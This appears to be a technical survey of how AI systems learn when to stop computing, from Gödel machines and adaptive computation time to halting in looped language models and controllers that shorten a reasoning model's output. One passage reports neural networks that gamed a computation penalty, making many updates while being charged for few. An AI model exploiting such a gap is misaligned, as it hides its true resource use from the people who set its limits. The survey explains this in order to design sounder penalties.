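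The diagonal argument does not defeat the Gödel machine, because the machine only has to prove which of two values is larger and doesn't need exact forecasts of its own behaviour. Schmidhuber's example is a change that would double the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the value of either course.

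Or suppose a robot's fridge is empty at 8:00 in the evening and the shops close at 8:30. The robot doesn't have time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than continuing to plan. It can work out the route, and everything less urgent, later.

When the machine can't find a proof, it leaves its code as it is, however good the rewrite would have been. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, even with unlimited time. With limited time, the machine also misses rewrites whose proofs are too long for it to find.

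The proof searcher that Schmidhuber describes tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If a suitable program exists, the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that program would take alone. For a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, the constant is on the order of 10²⁰, so a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 3,000 years for each step of that program. This figure does not apply to every Gödel machine, because one could start with a better searcher or reuse methods from earlier proofs.

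Until the machine finds its first proof, its designer's choices determine how much time it spends searching. If the searcher takes half of the computer's time and never succeeds, the machine may earn much less than its first program would have earned alone. It has no proof that the search was worth starting. It might find a rewrite that reduces the searcher's share of the time, but it has to search for that rewrite too.

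In response to worries about unprovable improvements, Schmidhuber says that people could not do much with them either. Yet people often adopt a change because it seems to work, and so do some programs. Schmidhuber and colleagues had earlier built learners that modified themselves and periodically undid changes that had not led to faster rewards. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the earlier learners only measured how useful past changes had been. But those learners could benefit from a change without proving anything about it, at the risk of keeping one that had succeeded by luck.

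A Gödel machine can also use evidence from trials if its axioms include probability theory and suitable assumptions about the environment. The designer has to supply those assumptions, and a proof based on false ones can justify a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to include among the initial axioms to save the machine the time of proving them.

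## Stopping rules learned in advance

A training program can give an agent a ready-made stopping rule, just as a designer can give the Gödel machine ready-made theorems. The program computes in advance when the agent should stop deliberating, and the agent then only applies the rule. Spreading the one-time computation of training over all later uses of the rule is called amortisation.

Suppose training a stopping rule takes one million units of computing time, and the rule then saves 0.5 units per decision. The savings make up for the training time after two million decisions. If applying the rule also takes time, the number of decisions needed is F/(s − m), where F is the training time, s is the time saved per decision and m is the time taken to apply the rule once. With m at 0.1, that is 2.5 million decisions. With m at 0.5, the savings never make up for the training time.

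The designer still has to forecast the saving and the number of uses, but only once, so even a careful study adds little work per use. As with a performance profile, the greater danger is that the agent's problems change. If they change after a million decisions and the rule stops helping, its savings will have offset only half of what training required.

### Fitting a rule between two bounds

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) train a controller for the metalevel decision processes described earlier. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates a computation's benefit from two quantities that are easier to calculate: the myopic benefit, which is usually too low, and the value of perfect information, which is usually too high.

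The running example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado severely damages costs 20. Each city starts with a one-in-ten chance of severe damage. Without further information, the manager should evacuate every city, since not evacuating would cost 2 per city on average.

In one model, a weather simulation that predicts no severe damage lowers a city's estimated risk to one in twenty. The expected cost of staying is then 1, the same as evacuating, so the myopic benefit of a first simulation is zero. A second favourable simulation would lower the estimated risk to one in thirty and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. Both simulations are favourable with probability 0.855, so together they are worth about 0.29. Learning the city's true risk would be worth about 0.66. A myopic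 controller would not run the first simulation, even though running two is useful.

The trained controller estimates the value of a computation as

w₁ × (myopic benefit) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant facts) − w₄ × (cost).

The first three weights add up to 1. The second term covers every city, so it is the same for all simulations and helps only in deciding when to stop. The third term covers only the city a simulation is about, so it also helps in choosing which simulation to run. The weight on cost can exceed 1 to account for the cost of later computations.

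Training tries different weights on thousands of practice problems and keeps those with the best average result after costs. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses the results so far to choose which weights to try next. In the practice problems, the results of computations are drawn from a model, so no real weather simulations are needed. The model must accurately represent what each computation might reveal, which Callaway and colleagues list as a limitation.

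They tested the method on choices among two to five options with unknown success rates, and on planning a route through a branching tree whose rewards the agent could uncover one at a time. These are the average results after subtracting the cost of computation:

| Controller | Choosing an option | Planning, per step of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow to compute for the larger trees |
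| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (an extended version) |
| Trained weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| General-purpose deep learning | 0.58 | not tested |
| Always computes as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

When the task was to choose an option, the search for weights used 35,000 practice problems, including those used to compare the best candidates. The deep-learning controller used more than 200,000 and did worse. Building the two bounds into the rule left much less to learn.

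Training sometimes takes more work than calculating the optimal rule. In a simpler test, the agent had to predict one of two outcomes after at most 29 computations. After 1.25 million practice decisions, the trained controller came within about 5% of the optimum at every cost of computation. But this problem has only 465 possible states of evidence, so a designer could find the optimal policy exactly, with far less work, by working backwards through them. Training is more useful for the larger trees, where Callaway and colleagues estimated that finding the optimum would take well over six hours.

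For the tornado, they also included the time the controller takes. The manager has 24 hours on one supercomputer, and the controller needs 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation. To be cautious, they counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds. If a simulation takes 15 minutes, the manager can then run 95 instead of 96. The trained controller led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, for every simulation length they tried.

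Even when simulations were unrealistically short and the controller's own work halved the number it could run, it often still did better. It did worse once running a simulation took much less time than choosing one. These comparisons leave out training time, which Callaway and colleagues expect users to recover by facing the same kind of problem many times.

### How people learn when to think

People may learn stopping rules too. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) asks how people choose among the methods they know for solving a problem. Fully comparing the methods' costs and benefits would usually take longer than using the most accurate one, and it could lead to the regress of reasoning about reasoning, so earlier psychologists had mostly assumed that people repeat whatever has worked well on average.

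Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to make quick forecasts instead. From a few visible features of a problem, such as the number of options, a person predicts how good a method's answer will be and how long it will take. The value of using the method is then

predicted reward − (predicted time × what the person could otherwise earn per unit of time).

Each prediction is little more than a weighted sum, which the brain could plausibly compute in a fraction of a second. The model sometimes selects a method whose value is uncertain, because otherwise it might never learn that the method is better.

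One of their experiments tested whether people learn to think less when thinking doesn't pay. A hundred people had three blocks of four minutes to win as many points as possible. Each problem offered four or five gambles, and the participants had to click on boxes to see the payoffs. They could also pick a gamble without looking, or skip to the next problem. The screen showed the range of possible payoffs, which was one of four equally common types:

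| Range of payoffs | Best response |
|---|---|
| 990 to 1,010 | Pick any gamble without looking |
| −1,010 to −1,000 | Skip |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | Skip |
| −10 to 10 | Skip |

Skipping the third type makes sense even though studying the gambles could win a lot of points, because in the same time a participant could reach several problems of the first type and win about 1,000 points on each.

Participants saw the results of their choices only in the middle block. They looked at payoffs in 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. Their points per second rose significantly, while their average points per decision did not change significantly. This learning used up task time, since the clock kept running while they looked at payoffs that weren't worth checking.

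The participants may simply have become bored, so partway through a further experiment, Lieder and Griffiths made small-stakes problems the only way to win points. Participants then looked at more payoffs in those problems, which boredom would not explain. The average rose from 5.0 when the change came to 6.4 in the last block. Participants looked at slightly fewer payoffs in problems where every payoff was a loss.

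Another experiment supports the idea that people use the features of individual problems to choose a method. A hundred people practised two methods of sorting lists of numbers, then chose one for each of a series of new lists. One method, merge sort, is faster for long lists in nearly reverse order, and the other is faster for lists already nearly sorted. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was faster. Models that learned only which method was best on average did not reproduce this pattern. The longest practice list had 32 numbers and the long test lists had 49 to 64, so participants were applying what they had learned to unfamiliar lengths.

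### A network that learns when to stop

A neural network can learn a stopping rule as part of its ordinary training. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a widely used method for this, known as ACT. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it by repeating the same calculation. Normally it makes one update for each input. ACT lets it make several and learn how many each input needs.

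After each update, a small component called the halting unit turns the state into a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the answers it produced after each update. Each answer's weight is its halting number, except that the last answer's weight is the remainder, the amount needed to make the weights sum to 1.

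Suppose the network is estimating a probability, and the halting unit produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Update | Halting number | Running total | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 (the remainder) |

The network stops after the third update. Its output is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.65.

Without a charge for time, the network would tend to continue for as long as possible. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost, which is the number of updates plus the remainder, or 3.2 here. Training adjusts the network to reduce

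error + τ × ponder cost,

where τ is a price that the designer chooses. At τ = 0.01, this input adds 0.032 to the total.

The ponder cost includes the remainder because training works by small adjustments. A tiny change in a halting number rarely changes the number of updates, so the count alone would give training no direction, but the remainder does change. If the first two halting numbers rise to 0.4 and 0.58, the remainder shrinks to 0.02 and the ponder cost falls to 3.02. If the second then rises to 0.6, the total reaches 1 and the network stops after two updates. The remainder grows to 0.6, because the first answer has a weight of 0.4, but the ponder cost still drops to 2.6.

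The halting unit needs very little computation. In one of Graves's networks, the state has 128 numbers, so the unit performs 128 multiplications per update, while updating the state takes at least 128 × 128 = 16,384. The unit's computation is also the same for every update, and no further process decides whether to run it, so a single penalty per update can account for both computations and end the regress.

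#### What the extra updates achieved

ACT helped most with parity. The network received a list of 64 values, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. Without ACT it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. The most successful networks made more updates when the list contained more non-zero values.

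ACT reduced the error in sorting numbers from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. ACT made little difference to the error in predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. The network made few extra updates on that task, most of them at spaces and punctuation marks and almost none for random identification numbers, which no amount of computation could predict.

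Graves found that the results depended heavily on the time penalty τ, and that there was no obvious way to choose it. He suggested that a designer could set τ on principle if time and errors had a common measure, such as money. For the artificial tasks, he instead tried 37 values from 0.0001 to 1 and trained 20 networks at each, which means up to 740 networks per task. ACT learns how long to compute for a given τ, but its ponder cost doesn't include the computation used to choose τ.

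### A network that looked cheaper than it was

Graves reports in a footnote that he also tried charging for the expected number of updates. This number comes from treating each halting number as the probability of stopping at that update if the network hasn't stopped already. It seems a natural quantity to charge for because it changes smoothly and therefore suits training better than a count.

Networks trained this way learned to make many updates while being penalized for only a few. Suppose the halting unit produces 0.98 after the first update, 0 after each of the next eight, and 1 after the tenth. The penalty is based on the expected number of updates, which is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. But the network makes ten updates, because the total doesn't reach 0.99 until the tenth.

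The tenth answer has a weight of only 0.02, but the networks offset this by producing very large numbers in their last answer. If the first answer has a size of 1 and the tenth a size of 1,000, they contribute 0.98 and 20 to the output, so the output comes almost entirely from computation that the penalty left out.

Graves writes that the networks learn to "cheat", but this doesn't require any intention. Training keeps whatever adjustments reduce the combined error and penalty, and the penalty depended on numbers that the network produced. The expected value was calculated correctly, but the problem arose because the penalty was based on that average while a threshold determined when the network stopped.

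ACT's own ponder cost would be 10.02 for this run, because it includes the actual count of updates. A network can reduce that count only by making fewer updates. When an agent has some influence over the figures used to penalize its computation, penalizing measured computation is therefore safer than penalizing the agent's forecast of it. A forecast may still be useful for planning, but if training rewards a low forecast, the forecast can fall while the computation stays the same.

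### Stopping at random

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) also uses stopping probabilities, but its network stops according to them. After each update, a random draw determines whether the network stops. When it stops, it returns its latest answer rather than an average. With the numbers from the loophole, it would stop after one update 98% of the time, and making the tenth answer larger would not help. The expected number of updates now equals the average number the network actually makes.

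Suppose the network may make at most three updates, and its probability of stopping is 0.3 after the first and, if it continues, 0.5 after the second. It stops after the first with probability 0.3, after the second with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and after the third with the remaining 0.35. On average it makes 2.05 updates.

Training reduces

Σ pₙ × (error of answer n) + β × KL(p, prior),

where pₙ is the probability of stopping after update n. The first part scores every answer separately, whereas ACT scores only their average. In the second, KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The prior is a set of stopping probabilities that the designer chooses, typically a constant chance of stopping after each update. A chance of 0.1, for example, corresponds to ten updates on average. This is easier to interpret than τ, although it still doesn't tell the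 network what an update costs.

PonderNet was also less sensitive than ACT to the designer's choice of settings. On parity, it failed only when the prior allowed for about one update. With a prior of ten updates, it settled at about three. ACT solved the same task at only a few values of τ, and its results varied widely between runs. When Banino and colleagues trained both on lists with up to 48 non-zero values and tested them on lists with 49 to 96, PonderNet was almost always right and ACT did no better than chance. On these harder lists, PonderNet increased its updates to about five.

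On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet needed 1,658 steps and a similar network with ACT needed 10,161. Both solved all 20.

### Halting in looped language models

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) points out that designers of later networks often left out ACT. But learned halting returned in 2025 and 2026 with looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, whereas an ordinary language model uses a stack of different layers. The looped model can therefore, in principle, use fewer loops for an easy token than for a hard one.

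*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) examined a model that always runs 24 loops. About half the tokens had reached their final prediction by loop 16, and 81% had done so by loop 23. If each token stopped as soon as its prediction settled, the model would save at least 19% of its loops. But the only way to confirm that a prediction has settled is to run the remaining loops, so a halting unit has to forecast whether they would change it.

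Some designers avoid the issue during training by fixing the number of loops, as *LT2* (2026) does while the model learns from text. Others train the halting unit on a different target. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), it learns to predict whether the current answer is correct, and the program stops when the estimated probability exceeds one half. This prediction is easy to train, but it doesn't measure the value of another step. A program stuck on a wrong answer will keep going to its limit even when further steps can't help.

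#### Predicted loops and actual loops

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found a gap much like the one in Graves's footnote. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and at most eight loops per token. In the models that learned from a weighted average of the states after each loop, as in ACT, the halting units predicted fewer than four loops per token. But when these models ran with the standard rule, which stops once the halting probabilities add up to 90%, they took between 7.6 and 7.9 loops per token on average.

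Suppose the halting unit gives a token an 80% chance of stopping after two loops and a 20% chance of stopping after eight. The average is 3.2 loops, but the cumulative probability of stopping passes 90% only at the eighth loop, so the token always runs all eight.

Lowering the threshold makes tokens stop earlier, but these models then predict text badly because training scored only the average of the states, never the single state at which a token stops. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out more generally that a halting mechanism also determines which loops receive training, and so shapes the states it later selects from.

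Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, solved this problem, but only with a strong prior in favour of stopping early. With a weak prior, the halting unit favoured late loops, so training improved mainly those loops and the early ones remained poor. These are the average numbers of loops for models with 370 million parameters:

| | Trained on the average | Every loop scored, strong prior |
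|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the halting unit | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Run by each token | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Run when 32 texts share the computation | 8.0 | 4.4 |

The second model stops at a total of 30% instead of 90%, which is why it runs fewer loops than its halting unit predicts.

The last row matters because servers usually generate many texts together. If four tokens need 2, 3, 3 and 7 loops, the group takes 7. With 32 texts at once, the second model ran about 1.6 times as fast as with all eight loops, and it would have run about 2.3 times as fast without the wait for the slowest token.

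Wu and colleagues compared these models with others that had no halting unit and ran a fixed number of loops for every token. At about three loops, the models with a halting unit predicted text slightly better. Most of this lead disappeared when they counted the loops that a group of 32 texts actually runs. Even with one text at a time, halting did not beat a model trained to always run three loops, so a well-chosen fixed number was hard to improve on, as in the sampling example.

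Wu and colleagues also propose a way to check in advance whether a halting unit is worth training. The designer takes a model without a halting unit and measures how much worse its predictions are with three loops than with eight. If the difference is small, stopping early is unlikely to beat running every loop, so a halting unit would add little. The check takes little work compared with training. Their own experiments took on the order of 100,000 hours of processor time.

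#### What a trained rule adds

Ouro is a publicly released looped model with a trained halting unit. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, points out that Ouro's released code runs every loop and uses the halting unit only to select which loop's result to read, which saves no computation. Pagadala instead used the unit to decide when a four-loop version should stop working on a multiple-choice question, and calculated the savings from records of complete runs.

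Pagadala compared Ouro's halting unit with a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from signs such as Ouro's current confidence whether its answer will change in later loops. Pagadala set both rules on practice questions, aiming to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, and tested them on 4,750 new questions. When the practice results had to meet this limit with a margin for chance, the probe saved 23.9% of the loops and the halting unit saved 18.6%. Without the margin, the halting unit saved 35.9% and the probe 33.7%, but accuracy fell by more than the limit in five of six tests.

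Each use of the probe took only 1.4% to 5% of the time of one loop, but subtracting this control overhead reduced the probe's lead from 5.3 percentage points to 3.8, a loss of more than a quarter.

The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. On a set of questions about social situations that was not in its training data, it stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. Ouro's halting unit stayed within the limit.

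Pagadala also tried a rule with no trained parts, which stops when the model's probabilities for the possible answers barely change from one loop to the next. On the main test, it saved almost exactly as much computation as the probe, with a difference well within the range of chance. If the probe saves nothing extra, using it will never make up for the computation needed to train it. The simpler rule still needs preparation, because Pagadala had to use the practice questions to choose how small a change should count as settled.

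## Language models that decide how long to reason

Unlike looped models, most reasoning models write out their extra work before they answer. The text contains trial steps, checks and corrections, and the model could stop and answer after any paragraph. This fits the metalevel decision process described earlier. The state is the text so far, and the actions are to write another paragraph or to answer.

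Every token a model writes while reasoning takes time and money. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimates that seven current reasoning models took 73 seconds per multiple-choice question on average and cost $4.44 per 1,000 questions. Later tokens also take more computation, because the model refers back to what it has already written. The formula in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) implies that, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a token preceded by 15,000 others takes twice as much arithmetic as the first.

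Much of the text a model generates while reasoning may add nothing. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting the handshakes at a party where six witches each shake hands with ten sorcerers and nobody else shakes hands. A reasoning model multiplied 6 by 10 almost at once, then confirmed the result by several other methods, using 2,479 tokens in all.

Further reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ni and colleagues point out that a model's confidence in its current answer is not enough to determine whether it should keep reasoning. A model with low confidence may be close to a better answer, or it may be stuck.

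Designers have trained the controller into the model itself, put it in a second model that reads the text, or put it in a small network attached to the model's internal calculations.

### Control trained into the model

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a reward for training:

reward = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

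Here x is the question, y the correct answer and z the written reasoning. The first term uses the probability that the model gives the correct answer after the reasoning, and the second uses the probability without the reasoning. γ is the penalty for each token.

Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model writes 100 tokens. If they raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39 − 1 = 0.39. If they raise it from 0.8 to 0.95, the reward is 0.17 − 1 = −0.83.

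An agent uses Russell and Wefald's formula to make a forecast before it computes. This reward can be calculated only in training, because it requires the correct answer and the finished reasoning. Training is meant to teach the model habits that work as if it had made the forecast.

In each round of training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for every question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those with above-average rewards and trained the original model to imitate them. The second term of the reward is the same for all four, so it cancels out of this comparison, and the method doesn't directly test whether any of the reasoning was worth writing. If the four rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, training keeps the last two, although an immediate answer would have earned zero.

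The method still shortened the reasoning considerably. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 under STaR, an earlier method that selects reasoning only by whether it reaches the right answer. Accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9% under STaR, a difference within the margin of error. A smaller model wrote 171 tokens instead of 223, and it wrote up to half as much on questions it could answer without reasoning as on the others.

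This controller needs no separate computation when it runs, because the decision to stop is part of producing the next token. The extra computation happens in training, where five rounds required about 57,000 pieces of reasoning, or some 11.5 million tokens at 200 tokens each. The trained model uses 107 fewer tokens per answer than the 8-billion-parameter model simply prompted to reason, so it must answer about 107,000 questions to offset those training tokens alone.

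Those models generated a few hundred tokens at most, whereas current ones often generate thousands. A 2026 successor, TH2T, trains a reasoning model in two stages to recognise how hard a problem is and to leave out redundant steps. According to figures that Wen and colleagues reproduce, it shortened the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 32.6% and raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 54.5%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it shortened the output by 36.4% but lowered accuracy by one point. The training has to be repeated for each new model.

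Other methods train a model to respect a limit that the user sets. *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes BudgetThinker, which inserts markers into the reasoning to report how many tokens remain. An ordinary program can count the tokens, and the model learns to use the count. Predicting how many tokens a problem will need is harder than counting them. Zhao, Qi and Sun (2026), in *Roi-reasoning*, treat solving several problems within one strict token limit as a form of the knapsack problem. The model has to anticipate how difficult each problem will be, and they note that language models have no built-in estimate of how much computation a task requires.

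### A second model that reads the reasoning

MetaCtrl leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds a controller, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The reasoner pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads the problem and the reasoning and chooses one of four actions:

- **Continue** adds nothing.
- **Fast** adds a sentence asking for only the essential steps.
- **Skip** asks the reasoner to go to the answer with as little reasoning as necessary.
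- **Stop** tells the reasoner that it has reasoned enough and asks for a brief conclusion.

On the handshake problem, the controller chose "continue", "skip" and "stop", and the whole run took 409 tokens.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error, with eight attempts at each problem. A wrong answer earns −1. A correct one earns

1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L)/(L_max − L_min),

where L is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at that problem.

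If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they receive rewards of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Attempts of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens would receive the same rewards, because a correct attempt's reward depends on its rank by length, not on the number of tokens it uses. The controller also has no incentive to abandon a hopeless problem early, because every wrong answer receives −1 regardless of length.

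The reward does not count the controller's own tokens. Training can shift computation to wherever it is not penalized, as it did in Graves's networks. The controller has little room for this, because its instructions limit it to one line per decision and the number of paragraphs in the reasoner's text determines the number of decisions.

With a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, MetaCtrl raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut output by 53.3% on tests in mathematics, science and programming. Some of the individual gains are small in absolute terms; for example, a rise from 50.0% to 56.7% on one mathematics competition is two more problems solved out of thirty. Without further training, the same controller halved the output of a different reasoner with 14 billion parameters and raised its accuracy by 2.9 points.

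The controller learned, in large part, not to intervene in the reasoning. On the hardest problems in one mathematics test, it chose "fast" for 87% of its decisions before training and "continue" for 77% afterwards. Larger general-purpose models did worse in the same role. Using GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller reduced output on that test by 54%, but it also lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 76.4%, compared with 88.0% for MetaCtrl.

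#### What the controller adds

The reward ignores the controller's tokens, but the reported lengths include those it writes and leave out those it reads. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, and that amount is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. If the controller reads each of the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's tokens once, it adds about four-sevenths of the reasoner's work. On this rough estimate, the saving in arithmetic is about 27%, compared with the 53% saving in reported length. With the 32-billion-parameter reasoner, the saving falls only from 46% to 39% because the controller is smaller relative to the reasoner.

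The controller adds much less to the delay, because a model can process many tokens at once when it reads but must write them one after another. Wen and colleagues timed complete runs with both models on one graphics processor:

| Reasoner and test | Tokens saved | Time saved, controller included |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| 8 billion, AMC (mathematics) | 49.1% | 49.5% |
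| 8 billion, GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.5% | 73.3% |
| 14 billion, MATH-500 | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| 14 billion, AMC | 53.7% | 52.3% |
| 14 billion, GPQA Diamond | 62.4% | 65.2% |

In some rows, the proportion of time saved exceeds the proportion of tokens saved, possibly because tokens at the end of a long text are the slowest to produce.

Running a second model takes memory and processor time as well as adding delay. On the shared processor, the controller occupied 18% of the memory, which the reasoner could otherwise have used. When the controller had its own processor, the smaller reasoner took 15.7 seconds on MATH-500 instead of 31.6. But the run then used 31.4 seconds of processor time across the two processors, so an owner who dedicates both to it saves almost no processor time. One controller could serve several reasoners, which would reduce the extra processor time for each.

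The timing of the checks also matters. When Wen and colleagues made the controller intervene every 300 tokens instead of at the ends of paragraphs, output grew by 15% to 187% across all five tests. Unlike a check in the delivery example, which used some resources but left the search unchanged, each intervention here adds a sentence to the text and so changes what the reasoner writes next.

### A probe on the model's internal states

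A model computes a long list of numbers for every token, and a probe can make predictions from them. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe avoids processing the text from scratch, which a second language model would have to do.

Ni and colleagues built a probe of this kind, BELT, to maximise

utility = correctness − λ × tokens,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of a token. At λ = 0.00001, a thousand tokens are worth one percentage point of accuracy.

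Suppose the model has written 4,000 tokens and its current answer has a 70% chance of being right. Finishing its reasoning would take another 6,000 tokens and raise that chance to 78%. With a penalty of λ = 0.00001 per token, stopping is worth 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 and finishing is worth 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68, so the model should continue. Doubling λ lowers these values to 0.62 and 0.58, so it should stop.

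Even this comparison undervalues continuing, because the model could also stop somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens. The probe therefore predicts four things: whether the present answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will be available at any later point, and whether the final answer will be the same as the present one. The last prediction is useful even when the model may be wrong, because if the answer will not change, the remaining reasoning is wasted either way. Adding this prediction to the first two improved the results at every price tested.

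None of the probe's four predictions depends on the price, so Ni and colleagues train the probe once and then fit a simple rule that turns its output into a decision to stop. For a new price, they refit this rule or move its threshold. OS-Pruner, the strongest earlier method in their tests, instead trains its controller directly on the utility at one price.

They also tried direct training on their own probe, but it failed because the probe learned either to always stop or to never stop. Training improves a policy by adjusting decisions that could go either way, so once every decision is nearly certain, training can do little to correct the policy.

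On five mathematics tests that were not among its training sources, BELT cut token use by 41% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 51% with a 7-billion-parameter one, without losing accuracy. When the larger model used 40% fewer tokens, its accuracy was above 81%, compared with 78.6% for full runs, which suggests that some of the later reasoning made answers worse. Ni and colleagues found the savings by comparing settings on the test questions, which could overstate the method's benefits. But when they chose a setting on half of the questions and applied it to the other half, the mathematics figures changed by less than one point.

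A fixed limit was again hard to beat on some problems. When the smaller model was allowed to lose one point of accuracy, the recommended version of BELT saved 46% in mathematics, while the best fixed limits saved 21%. On one set of programming problems, which BELT had not been trained for, it saved 38% and fixed limits saved 47%.

#### What the probe adds

The utility function penalizes every token the model writes, including the answer it gives when the controller stops it, but not the computation used by the probe. For the smaller model, the probe adds between 0.9% and 2.7% to the arithmetic for each token, depending on the length of the text so far. Using 41% fewer tokens therefore reduces the arithmetic by 39% to 40%.

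Training the probe for the smaller model takes about 10 hours on one graphics processor, while OS-Pruner takes about 51 hours for one price and 255 for five. These figures exclude preparing the training examples, which required the model to repeatedly interrupt its reasoning and give an answer. Ni and colleagues graded about 385,000 such answers in one set of about 10,600 recorded runs.

The probe also needs the model's internal numbers. Wang and colleagues note that companies that sell access to a model often reveal only its text. In that case, a customer has to use a controller that reads that text.

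### When a 50% saving disappears

Wang and colleagues charge a controlled run for everything it uses:

total cost = reasoning + every check + the final answer, if the reasoner has to give it separately.

The models' list prices can be used to calculate how much checking reduces the savings from stopping early. Suppose Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs $1.28 per million tokens written and $0.32 per million tokens read, takes 10,000 tokens to answer a question without a controller. A controller checks every 500 tokens and stops the run at the tenth check, after 5,000 tokens. Each check must read the reasoning plus 500 tokens of question and instructions.

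The controller could be another language model at the same prices. It could also be Jev, a model that scores a fixed list of options without writing anything and costs $0.042 per million tokens read. These are the costs in dollars per 1,000 questions:

| Controller | Reasoning | Controller's reading | Controller's writing | Total | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.80 | 0 | 0 | 12.80 | none |
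| A free one | 6.40 | 0 | 0 | 6.40 | 50% |
| Jev, reading the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 6.40 | 0.61 | 0 | 7.01 | 45% |
| Language model, reading the last 500 tokens and writing 10 | 6.40 | 3.20 | 0.13 | 9.73 | 24% |
| The same, but writing 200 tokens per check | 6.40 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 12.16 | 5% |
| Language model, reading all the reasoning so far and writing 10 | 6.40 | 10.40 | 0.13 | 16.93 | a loss of 32% |

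The reasoner saves half of its tokens in every row with a controller. In the last row, the controller reads the first paragraph ten times, the next nine times, and so on, so the amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of checks. Providers often charge less for text they have kept from an earlier request, which would reduce this cost. But the table leaves out any charge for the reasoner to reread its own text when it resumes after a pause.

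In the row where the controller writes 200 tokens per check, it is itself reasoning about whether to stop. A further controller could try to decide whether 200 tokens is the right amount, but it would have only the remaining 5% to work with.

### Savings with every check counted

To measure such costs on real questions, Wang and colleagues recorded full runs of seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice tests and calculated what each run would have cost under various stopping rules. Jev made the checks and, when a rule ended the run, chose the answer from the reasoning so far.

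A fixed limit of 1,500 tokens cut the cost to 34.5% of the full run and the time to 31.5%, and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. When the reasoner itself had to answer from its unfinished text, the cost was 38.3% of the full run and accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The choice of which model answers after the cutoff therefore affected accuracy more than cost.

Much of the saving needed no intermediate checks at all. These rules allow the limit to differ for each combination of model and test:

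| Rule | Saving in money | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 63.3% | −0.13 points |
| Limit, plus a stop when Jev is confident and its answer is stable | 68.8% | −0.42 points |
| Limit, plus the best of several stopping rules on practice questions | 71.3% | −0.58 points |

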